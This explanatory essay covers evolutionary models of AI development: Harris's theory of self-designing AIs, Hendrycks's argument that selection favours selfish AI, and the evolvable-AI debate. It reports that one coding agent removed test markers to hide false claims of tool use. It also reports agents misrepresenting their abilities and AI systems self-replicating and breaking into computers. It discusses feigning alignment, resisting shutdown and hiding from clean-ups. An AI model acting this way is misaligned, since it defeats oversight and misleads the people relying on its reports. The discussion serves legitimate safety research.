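*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) used sibling pairs in place of grandparent-grandchild pairs in its tests on language models, because both kinds of pair are two rounds of fine-tuning apart. If fine-tuning changes siblings in the same direction, as metadata on Hugging Face suggest, the two kinds of pair are not equivalent. Records made during development would be better evidence than either method provides, but for closed models only the companies have them.

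Nobody appears to have published a Price analysis of AI model versions. The data from Hugging Face come closest to what one would need. They include reported parents, numbers of descendants and some traits, but not tests of behaviour. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) could serve as a template, since it uses the equation to study how online communities change their rules. It attributes the covariance to "selective forces" and the rest of the change to "stochastic forces". The label "stochastic" wouldn't suit AI models, because the transmission term would include everything that developers changed on purpose.

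## What happens when AI systems design successors unlike themselves?

In the flattery example, developers decided how each successor would differ from its ancestor. AI systems now do a growing part of that work, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A system that designed its successor on its own might produce one that had almost nothing in common with it.

Kenneth Harris of University College London models a population of AI systems that design their own successors in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. A system's fitness in the model is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. Average fitness doesn't have to rise, and it can fall to zero. But Harris proves that it will approach the highest value within reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself.

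### Why average fitness can fall

Harris first uses the Price equation to derive the usual version of Fisher's theorem for ordinary biological evolution. Without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, until only the fittest of the original types remain.

When successors can differ from their ancestors, the transmission term can outweigh the selection term. Suppose there are equal numbers of programs with fitness 1, 2 and 3, so the mean is 2 and the selection term is +0.333. If every program designs successors with half its own fitness, the transmission term is −1.167, and mean fitness falls to 1.167.

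Biological mutations also tend to lower fitness, but most are small and roughly reversible, so a population usually settles into a stable mixture in which mutation and selection balance. The population need not settle on the highest fitness peak, because offspring born on a tall, narrow peak soon mutate off it, while those on a low, broad one mostly stay. In Harris's formula for a case with two traits, a population on a peak no wider than a typical mutation loses 62% of its growth to mutation, and one on a peak ten times as wide loses about 10%. The population on the wide peak therefore grows faster even if the narrow peak is twice as high. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

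Self-designing systems may never reach such a balance, because they don't have to return to earlier designs. Harris therefore places all possible programs on an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of proposing each possible successor, which depends on its code and is beyond people's control. People control only fitness, by deciding which proposals to run and how much computing power to give them. They might base these decisions on how well a program does its other jobs, or on their own judgement after talking to it. A program that never produces a working successor has a fitness of zero.

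Harris chose a tree because there are so many possible programs that the same one is very unlikely to arise twice in a lineage. About 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion programs fit into a terabyte of memory. Even a copy counts as a new point on the tree. Every program has exactly one parent, so the ordinary Price equation applies.

The simplest tree is a single line, in which each program can propose only one successor. If the first program has a fitness of 1 and each successor has half its parent's fitness, mean fitness falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and approaches zero. Because there is only one program at a time, the entire decline is in the transmission term. Even if the people who allocate computing power measure exactly what they want, they have no better program to give it to.

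Branching doesn't necessarily help. Suppose every program is equally likely to produce a successor with 90% of its fitness or one with 50%. Mean fitness is 1 at the start, 0.7 after one generation and 0.53 after two. In the second step, selection adds 0.057 by favouring the better branch, but transmission removes 0.227. Since every possible successor is worse than its parent, fitness approaches zero.

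### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The table shows the size of each lineage, and A's share of the total, before people divide up the available computing power.

| Generations | A's lineage | B's lineage | A's share |
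|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 0.6% |

In the first generation, the Price equation's selection term favours A's lineage, because the term depends only on current fitness. To describe the long run, Harris defines a lineage exponent, g. Let Z(s) be the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. It equals the lineage's mean fitness in each generation so far, multiplied together. The exponent is the value that the s-th root of this product approaches:

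**g = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases**

It is the long-run growth factor per generation, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. To calculate it, we take the arithmetic mean of fitness across the lineage within each generation, and then the geometric mean of those averages over time.

The exponent can stay the same or fall from ancestor to descendant, but it can't rise, because a program's lineage includes the lineages of all its descendants. In a process Harris calls winnowing, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well at first.

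Equal exponents don't guarantee survival. If one lineage always has a fitness of 1 and another has fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, both exponents are 1, but after t − 1 generations the second lineage is 1/t of its original size. Some lineages have no exponent. If fitness switches between 1 and 2 and each period is vastly longer than all the earlier ones combined, the running geometric mean never converges. Harris handles these cases with upper and lower exponents, which are the highest and lowest values that the running mean keeps approaching.

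Engineers have met the same problem with coding agents that edit their own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between an agent's score on a programming benchmark and its potential to produce better agents, and it proposes estimating that potential by combining the scores of the agent's descendants. This estimate resembles the lineage exponent, though an engineer can observe only a finite number of descendants.

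### A minimum chance of doing no worse

Harris looks for conditions that would stop fitness from collapsing. The weaker one, η-preservation (η is the Greek letter eta), requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. If w* is the highest reachable fitness, or the ceiling that reachable programs approach, then:

**lower lineage exponent of the original program ≥ η × w***

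To prove this, we pick any reachable program and follow only the descendants reached through steps in which fitness did not fall. These descendants are all at least as fit as the chosen program, and at each step at least a share η of the successors are no less fit than their parents. The group therefore grows by a factor of at least η times the chosen program's fitness in every generation. The original program's lineage contains this group, so it must grow at least as fast in the long run. Choosing programs with fitness ever closer to w* gives the result.

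If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 50, the running geometric mean of fitness can't stay below 5 by any fixed margin. But the population's mean fitness can be below 5 in a particular generation, and it need not converge.

Harris constructs a case in which average fitness oscillates forever. Programs on a main line always have a fitness of 1. Each produces the next program on the line with probability η, and otherwise produces an inferior program. The inferior programs have a fitness of zero in one generation and b, a value between 0 and 1, in the next. Those with fitness b again have probability η of producing a successor as fit as themselves, and their other successors have a fitness of zero.

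If η and b are both 0.5, mean fitness in Harris's formulas eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625. The geometric mean of these values is 0.5, the guaranteed minimum. The main line survives, but in the long run it makes up only about 30% to 38% of the population because half of its successors are always inferior.

A program could meet this condition by proposing an exact copy of itself with probability η. But occasional copying isn't enough to raise mean fitness to its maximum. For example, a program with a fitness of 1 might copy itself half the time and otherwise produce a successor that doesn't work. If its copies do the same, mean fitness stays at 0.5.

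### Locked copies

The stronger condition, η-locking, solves this by requiring every program to have at least probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only ever produces further locked copies. A line of locked copies doesn't face Eigen's error threshold, because every copy in it is exact.

The table shows the effect of making 10% of every unlocked program's successors locked copies in the single line where each redesign halves fitness.

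| Generation | Mean fitness without copies | Mean fitness with 10% locked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

At first mean fitness falls in both cases. But the copies of the original program keep their fitness of 1 while the redesigned programs get worse, so selection favors the copies, which make up 93% of the population by the fifth generation. This only returns the population to where it began, because locking preserves good programs but doesn't create new ones.

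Harris proves that under η-locking, if reachable fitness has a finite upper limit w*, mean fitness always converges to w*. Suppose w* is 10 and η is 0.2. We can then divide the population into locked programs with fitness above 9 and all other programs.

Nothing enters the second group from the first, so it grows only through its own reproduction, by a factor of at most 9 per generation. Members with a fitness of 9 or less can't exceed that factor. Members with a fitness above 9 are all unlocked, so at least a fifth of their successors are locked copies that join the first group. Their successors that remain in the second group outnumber them by a factor of at most 0.8 × 10, or 8.

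Some reachable program has a fitness above 9, say 9.5, because otherwise the limit would be lower than 10. Its locked line grows by a factor of 9.5 each generation, so the first group outgrows the second and its share approaches 100%. The same argument works with 9.9 or 9.99 in place of 9, so the mean fitness approaches 10. Almost all the programs also end up with a fitness close to 10.

Mean fitness can approach a limit that no program reaches. In one of Harris's examples, successive designs have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each leaves some locked copies. Mean fitness approaches 1.

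The upper limit on fitness is essential. Suppose every new design is so much fitter than the last that its successors far outnumber the older locked copies. Each design turns 10% of its successors into locked copies and 1% into the next design, and the other 89% don't work. Mean fitness then grows without limit, but in every generation nearly 89% of the population is useless. Harris shows that with unlimited fitness and η-locking, mean fitness must keep setting new highs, but leaves open whether it can also keep returning to low values.

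### Does the guarantee require exact copying?

Locked copies are sufficient for mean fitness to converge to its maximum, but Harris doesn't show that they are necessary, and one of the paper's examples converges without them. In that example, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit by the same amount. This amount is 1/2 in the first generation and halves in each later one.

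No program in this tree has the same fitness as its parent, but the differences between a parent and its two successors cancel. The transmission term is therefore zero, and the short form of the Price equation applies exactly. Mean fitness starts at 1, stays there in the first generation, rises to 1.25 in the second and 1.45 in the third, and approaches the maximum of 2.

Winnowing explains this outcome. The original program and its fitter successor both have a lineage exponent of 2, but the less fit successor has an exponent of only 1. After even one downward step, the fitness of a program's descendants has a ceiling below 2, so other lineages eventually outgrow them. Almost the whole population therefore comes to descend from programs reached by upward steps alone, and the number of those steps keeps growing.

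Even the theorem about locked copies applies to programs with completely different designs, because its proof uses only the fact that all programs on a locked line have the same fitness and never leave the line. Exact copying is the most obvious way to keep fitness constant, but an exact copy could lose fitness if people changed what they reward.

Locking also has a drawback. Under the conditions of the theorem, locked programs eventually make up almost the entire population, so almost nothing is still redesigning itself. Developers might prefer to keep old versions available without committing most of their computing power to them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a system of self-modifying coding agents keeps an archive of earlier agents and can build on any of them, so it doesn't depend on a single line of descent. Harris suggests studying weaker kinds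 of preservation and partial inheritance, but has no general theorem for them yet.

### Fitness, usefulness and deception

High fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris models this by giving each program a utility, meaning its value to people, which may not be fully predictable from its fitness. The population's utility is the sum of the programs' utilities, weighted by their shares.

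Suppose average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes continuously with fitness. Under η-locking with limited fitness, expected utility then converges to the average utility of programs at the maximum fitness. That average could be low. For example, if average utility peaks at a fitness of 6 and then falls, a population that converges to a fitness of 10 will evolve past the most useful programs.

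The guarantee also fails if utility has no lower limit. Harris gives the example of utility equal to the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. A single such program makes the population's utility infinitely negative. Under the theorem, the share of low-fitness programs approaches zero, but that offers little protection if one of them can cause a catastrophe.

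Selection can also produce deception. Suppose human evaluators determine fitness, and a program's score is the sum of points for real usefulness and points for deceiving them into thinking it useful. If programs can earn up to 6 points for usefulness and up to 4 for deception, and can approach both limits at once, the maximum fitness is 10. Mean fitness can approach 10 only if both parts approach their limits, so selection that brings it close to 10 produces deception along with usefulness.

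Deception doesn't reduce usefulness in that case, but it could if programs had to trade one for the other. Suppose the best honest program earns 6 points for usefulness, and a rival earns 3 for usefulness and 4 for deception. The rival's total of 7 is higher, so it would displace the honest program under the conditions of the theorem. People would then get half as much real value.

### Would objective tests help?

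Harris tentatively recommends that people base fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of their own judgement. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. But selection would no longer specifically favour the ability to fool human evaluators.

A wrong target remains a problem even if a machine applies it perfectly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that choose between two actions in a changing environment and do best if they choose each as often as it succeeds. The agents create variants of themselves, keep the one that an evaluator ranks highest, and then learn from the evaluator. When the evaluator has the right target, the agents eliminate 99% of their initial shortfall in growth in about six generations with one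 variant per generation, and in about four with ten. When the target is wrong, they still improve quickly by the evaluator's measure, but more variants only bring them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

In that model, agents that already behave correctly can eventually take over, because their reproduction depends on real outcomes and not on the evaluator. This may take a long time. If the right frequency for one action is 60% and the evaluator's target is 70%, the number of correct agents grows only about 2.3% faster per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 400 generations to make up half the population. Harris's proposal lacks even this slow correction, because the test score determines which systems reproduce.

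In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated selection by imperfect tests. Each model held a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world, and models with better scores left more successors. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it scored well but was harmful. In the simplest simulations, when scores were unrelated to true value, deceptive beliefs averaged a quarter of the initial pool and about 35% of the final one. When scores matched true value perfectly, there were no deceptive beliefs. With a correlation of 0.8, the result still varied from run to run. In the most complex version, deception fell significantly without loss of test performance only when the evaluators became more accurate, the tests adapted and the models could mutate.

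These results don't contradict Harris, who expected reward hacking to continue, and the deceptive beliefs Eicher describes don't require anyone to be fooled in conversation. But reward hacking can be hard to distinguish from deception. Lo and Zhao cite a case from *Darwin Gödel Machine* in which an agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. It hid the evidence by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims, and the test, which involved no human judge, gave it a perfect score.

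### What the model leaves out

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. The programs can't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs do. They also can't change how they design successors as the population changes. The tree rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of old ones, though developers already merge models. Adding up the programs' separate utilities ignores any good or harm they can do only together.

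Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Harris, but later work covers some of what the model leaves out. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite the model as related work and build a different one in which people and AI systems affect each other's growth. Systems from the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once and may then need people to restore them. If people are more likely to restore systems that have helped them, selection can favour helpfulness even though helping takes resources that a system could have used to reproduce.

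This works only if people can distinguish helpful systems from unhelpful ones accurately enough, and if the systems can't easily restore themselves. People could also restrict systems they judge unhelpful. But when their judgement is imperfect, severe penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade control. Harris's model has no penalties, but its deception result also arises because people can reward only what they can detect.

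## Does this reasoning show that AI systems will evolve selfish traits?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build systems that aren't. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) described some misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with what people want) as inevitable under natural selection.

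Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps to propagate an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. The behaviour needn't be intentional. When male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, the mothers become ready to mate sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread faster than genes for sparing them. An AI system could behave selfishly by pretending to share its developers' aims until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, by charming users so that they wouldn't give it up, or by doing a job so cheaply that it replaced human workers. A system that helped other AI systems but not people would also count, because those systems would carry information similar to its own.

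Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect selfish traits to spread. If two systems work equally well but one is harder to switch off, that one is more likely to be running later. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Hendrycks also doubts that the usual evolutionary causes of altruism would protect people. Animals return favours when each side has something to offer, but people may have little to offer far more capable machines. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives, but an AI system's closest relatives are other AI systems.

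### Which steps follow from the equation?

| Step in the argument | What would support it |
|---|---|
| AI systems differ from one another | Observation |
| Later systems resemble earlier ones | Observation, including how much they resemble them |
| Some systems spread more than others | Observation |
| Selection pushes the average of a trait in the direction that goes with higher fitness | The Price equation |
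| Traits that harm people go with higher fitness | Measurements of both harm and spread |
| Developers don't undo the effect | Measurements of the transmission term over several generations |
| Competition stops people from choosing differently | Evidence about markets, regulation and military rivalry |

The first three steps are easy to accept. The last three carry most of the argument, and the equation doesn't support any of them.

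If selfishness means any behaviour that helps a system to spread, as in Hendrycks's definition, then selection favours it by definition, because the Price equation's selection term for fitness itself is never negative. But a translation program that spread because it was accurate would then be selfish too. The conclusion is alarming only if the behaviour helps systems to spread at people's expense. Whether such behaviour spreads better than helpfulness is an empirical question, which Hendrycks's definition makes easy to miss.

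Hendrycks cites some history as evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Deep learning systems can do far more, but even their developers don't fully understand how they work. Developers wanted performance and got opacity with it. This shows that competition can spread a trait nobody asked for, but opacity is very different from deception or a drive for power.

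An appendix to Hendrycks's paper adopts Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions, which rule out any directional bias in inheritance. Developers who train each successor to be less deceptive introduce such a bias, so AI development may not meet these conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection could still have an effect, but they don't show that deception will increase.

### Selection in an artificial market

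Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether a market could spread a trait it didn't reward. They gave populations of 20 AI agents 25 rounds of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded the prompts received any information about the payment rules.

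In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers were free but each token (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, so an agent lost money if it wrote more than 100 tokens. A third condition had no payments, and each round the researchers removed two agents at random and chose the parents of their replacements at random.

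| Condition | Accuracy, first and last rounds | Tokens per answer, first and last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market didn't reward wrong answers. Agents that showed less working were cheaper to run and made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. By the end, prompts in this market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

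The condition with random replacement gives a rough idea of the transmission term, because accuracy did not affect whether an agent left successors. If anything, accuracy rose in that condition, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. A bias in how the model reworded prompts therefore can't explain the collapse, which Pilgrim and colleagues attribute to selection.

The researchers compare the cheap, useless agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones. The comparison is fair, since the spread of these agents hurt anyone who needed a correct answer. But the researchers deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked, and the buyers in this market never checked the answers. Selection favoured accuracy when mistakes were expensive.

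Competition can also produce harmful behaviour without selection among agents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study in which Batu El and James Zou trained models to win an audience's approval, and the models' harmful behaviour increased. In another study, by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and began to misrepresent their abilities. If each agent counts as its own descendant, changes like these belong in the transmission term. These results support Hendrycks's worry about competition more than the claim that natural selection is the cause.

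### Are AI systems domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs meet the conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning includes breeding by people, but the examples of selfish animals come from blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

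Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI models qualify because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. If AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision, they would have "gone feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

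Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, in which populations can be closer to or further from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Developers borrow from rivals' systems as well as their own, redesign systems in large leaps and foresee some of the effects. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when lines of descent are this tangled. Tangled descent makes selection harder to measure but doesn't always weaken it. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to their neighbours as well as their offspring, and resistance spreads faster as a result.

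Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that a company under competitive pressure chooses whatever keeps it competitive, which may not be what its staff would prefer, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, even though people make the decisions. If one company selects against selfishness, a rival can release a more selfish system that spreads faster, and people may come to depend on it too heavily to remove it.

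Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers care about it and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its workings are more opaque, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

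The simulated market suggests that whether people notice the harm and act on it matters more than whether they do the selecting. People set the rules of the market that charged for tokens, and none of them wanted bad arithmetic. A plane crash is hard to hide, but if nobody checks a wrong answer, its producer loses nothing. Hendrycks's case would be stronger if, among equally capable AI systems, the more deceptive ones or those harder to shut down gained more users or successors. Boudry and Friederich's case would be stronger if such systems regularly lost users or their developers withdrew them.

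We can't settle this question from trends in the average. Boudry's later essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models do better on alignment tests, and calls this domestication at work. But retraining could improve every model's score even if the worst-behaved models left the most successors, as in the flattery example.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

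In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says the term means AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) summarise the ingredients as replication, heredity, variation and selection. Hendrycks's list doesn't include replication.

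Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, and then parasites of those parasites, but only within a sealed environment.

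The abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, proposes three safeguards: restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to disfavor deception and loss of control. The Royal Flemish Academy, with which Steels is affiliated, called for strict and full human control over AI agents that copy themselves (KVAB 2026).

The paper calls the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring. Farmers select for milk or fur, which has little to do with how easily they can control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could eventually let the systems escape control. Boudry answers that decades of selection for skill have not made chess programs harder to control. Chess programs are a weak test, though, because they can only choose moves. Agents that write code and use the internet would be a better test. The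 paper's case would be stronger if the more capable agents evaded restrictions more often, even after being trained not to.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that a company isn't the only selector. It might choose an obedient model, but platforms might then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals might favour versions that get past filters. Boudry compares this to dog breeding, where thousands of owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. Someone who picks a harmful AI system for profit is still a breeder in Boudry's sense, and that may be the right label, but the harmful trait would still spread.

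Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate. Suppose 1% of self-copying agents are good at hiding, and each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of the hidden ones. The hidden ones make up 34% of the survivors after one clean-up and 96% after two. The two clean-ups also cut the population to about 0.3% of its original size, so the outcome depends on how quickly the survivors multiply. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won.

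They disagree about how close this is. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Müller and colleagues don't present this copying as a result of evolution, but it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario. To show that evolution had begun, researchers would have to find inherited differences among the copies that affected how fast they multiplied.

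The reply also argues that even breeding under human control can fail, because people can test only how a complex system behaves. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a dog that bites one person in a million can't do much damage, whereas developers may run the same AI model a billion times.

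Boudry's other objection concerns deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns passes on more genes if the patterns fool predators. In Boudry's view, a language model's propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone, so its apparent deception only imitates human writing. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations.

That is a reasonable standard for calling deception an evolved adaptation, but Boudry is too confident that the necessary feedback doesn't exist. If customers keep using a model that hides its mistakes, and developers build on the models that customers use, then deception affects which models are propagated. In Harris's model, this is enough for selection to favour deception. The size of the effect in real markets is unknown, and the effect could be negative if developers usually catch the deception and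 retrain the model.

Müller and colleagues argue that the stakes justify regulation before these questions are settled. Boudry objects that too much caution can also do harm, for instance by delaying useful technologies, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

### Cowen's request for a model

In his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such drastic conclusions without an explicit model, when economics and evolutionary biology both have many. Cowen named two things that a model should include. People will spread the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and few people want ruthless assistants. People can also reward AI systems for good work through contracts, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

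Cowen was right to ask for a model, but neither assumption guarantees a good outcome. A system can please people by flattering them. A contract works only if the employer can judge the results and the system responds to the reward. Harris and Lo and Zhao have since published models that allow for human choice. In these models, selection can favour either helpfulness or deception, depending largely on what people can detect.

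As a simpler model, suppose AI agents that cheat leave 50% more successors than honest ones, but people catch and withdraw 10% of the cheats before they leave any. Cheats then leave an average of 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, successors for every one an honest agent leaves. If developers also train the cheating out of some of those successors, the calculation is the same as for Eigen's error threshold. While cheats are rare, they can spread only if more than 1/1.35, or about 74%, of their successors still cheat.

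| Cheats caught | Successors cured by retraining | Long-run share of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

Cheating has the same advantage in every row, but it takes over in one case and dies out in two. If training also turned some honest agents into cheats, a few cheats would always remain. Hendrycks's conclusion requires values like those in the first row, and Boudry and Friederich expect values closer to those in the last two rows. Nobody has measured these rates for deception in AI systems on the market.

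Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models, so that regulators can tell when a system can evolve. Researchers could combine these records with deception tests to measure these rates.
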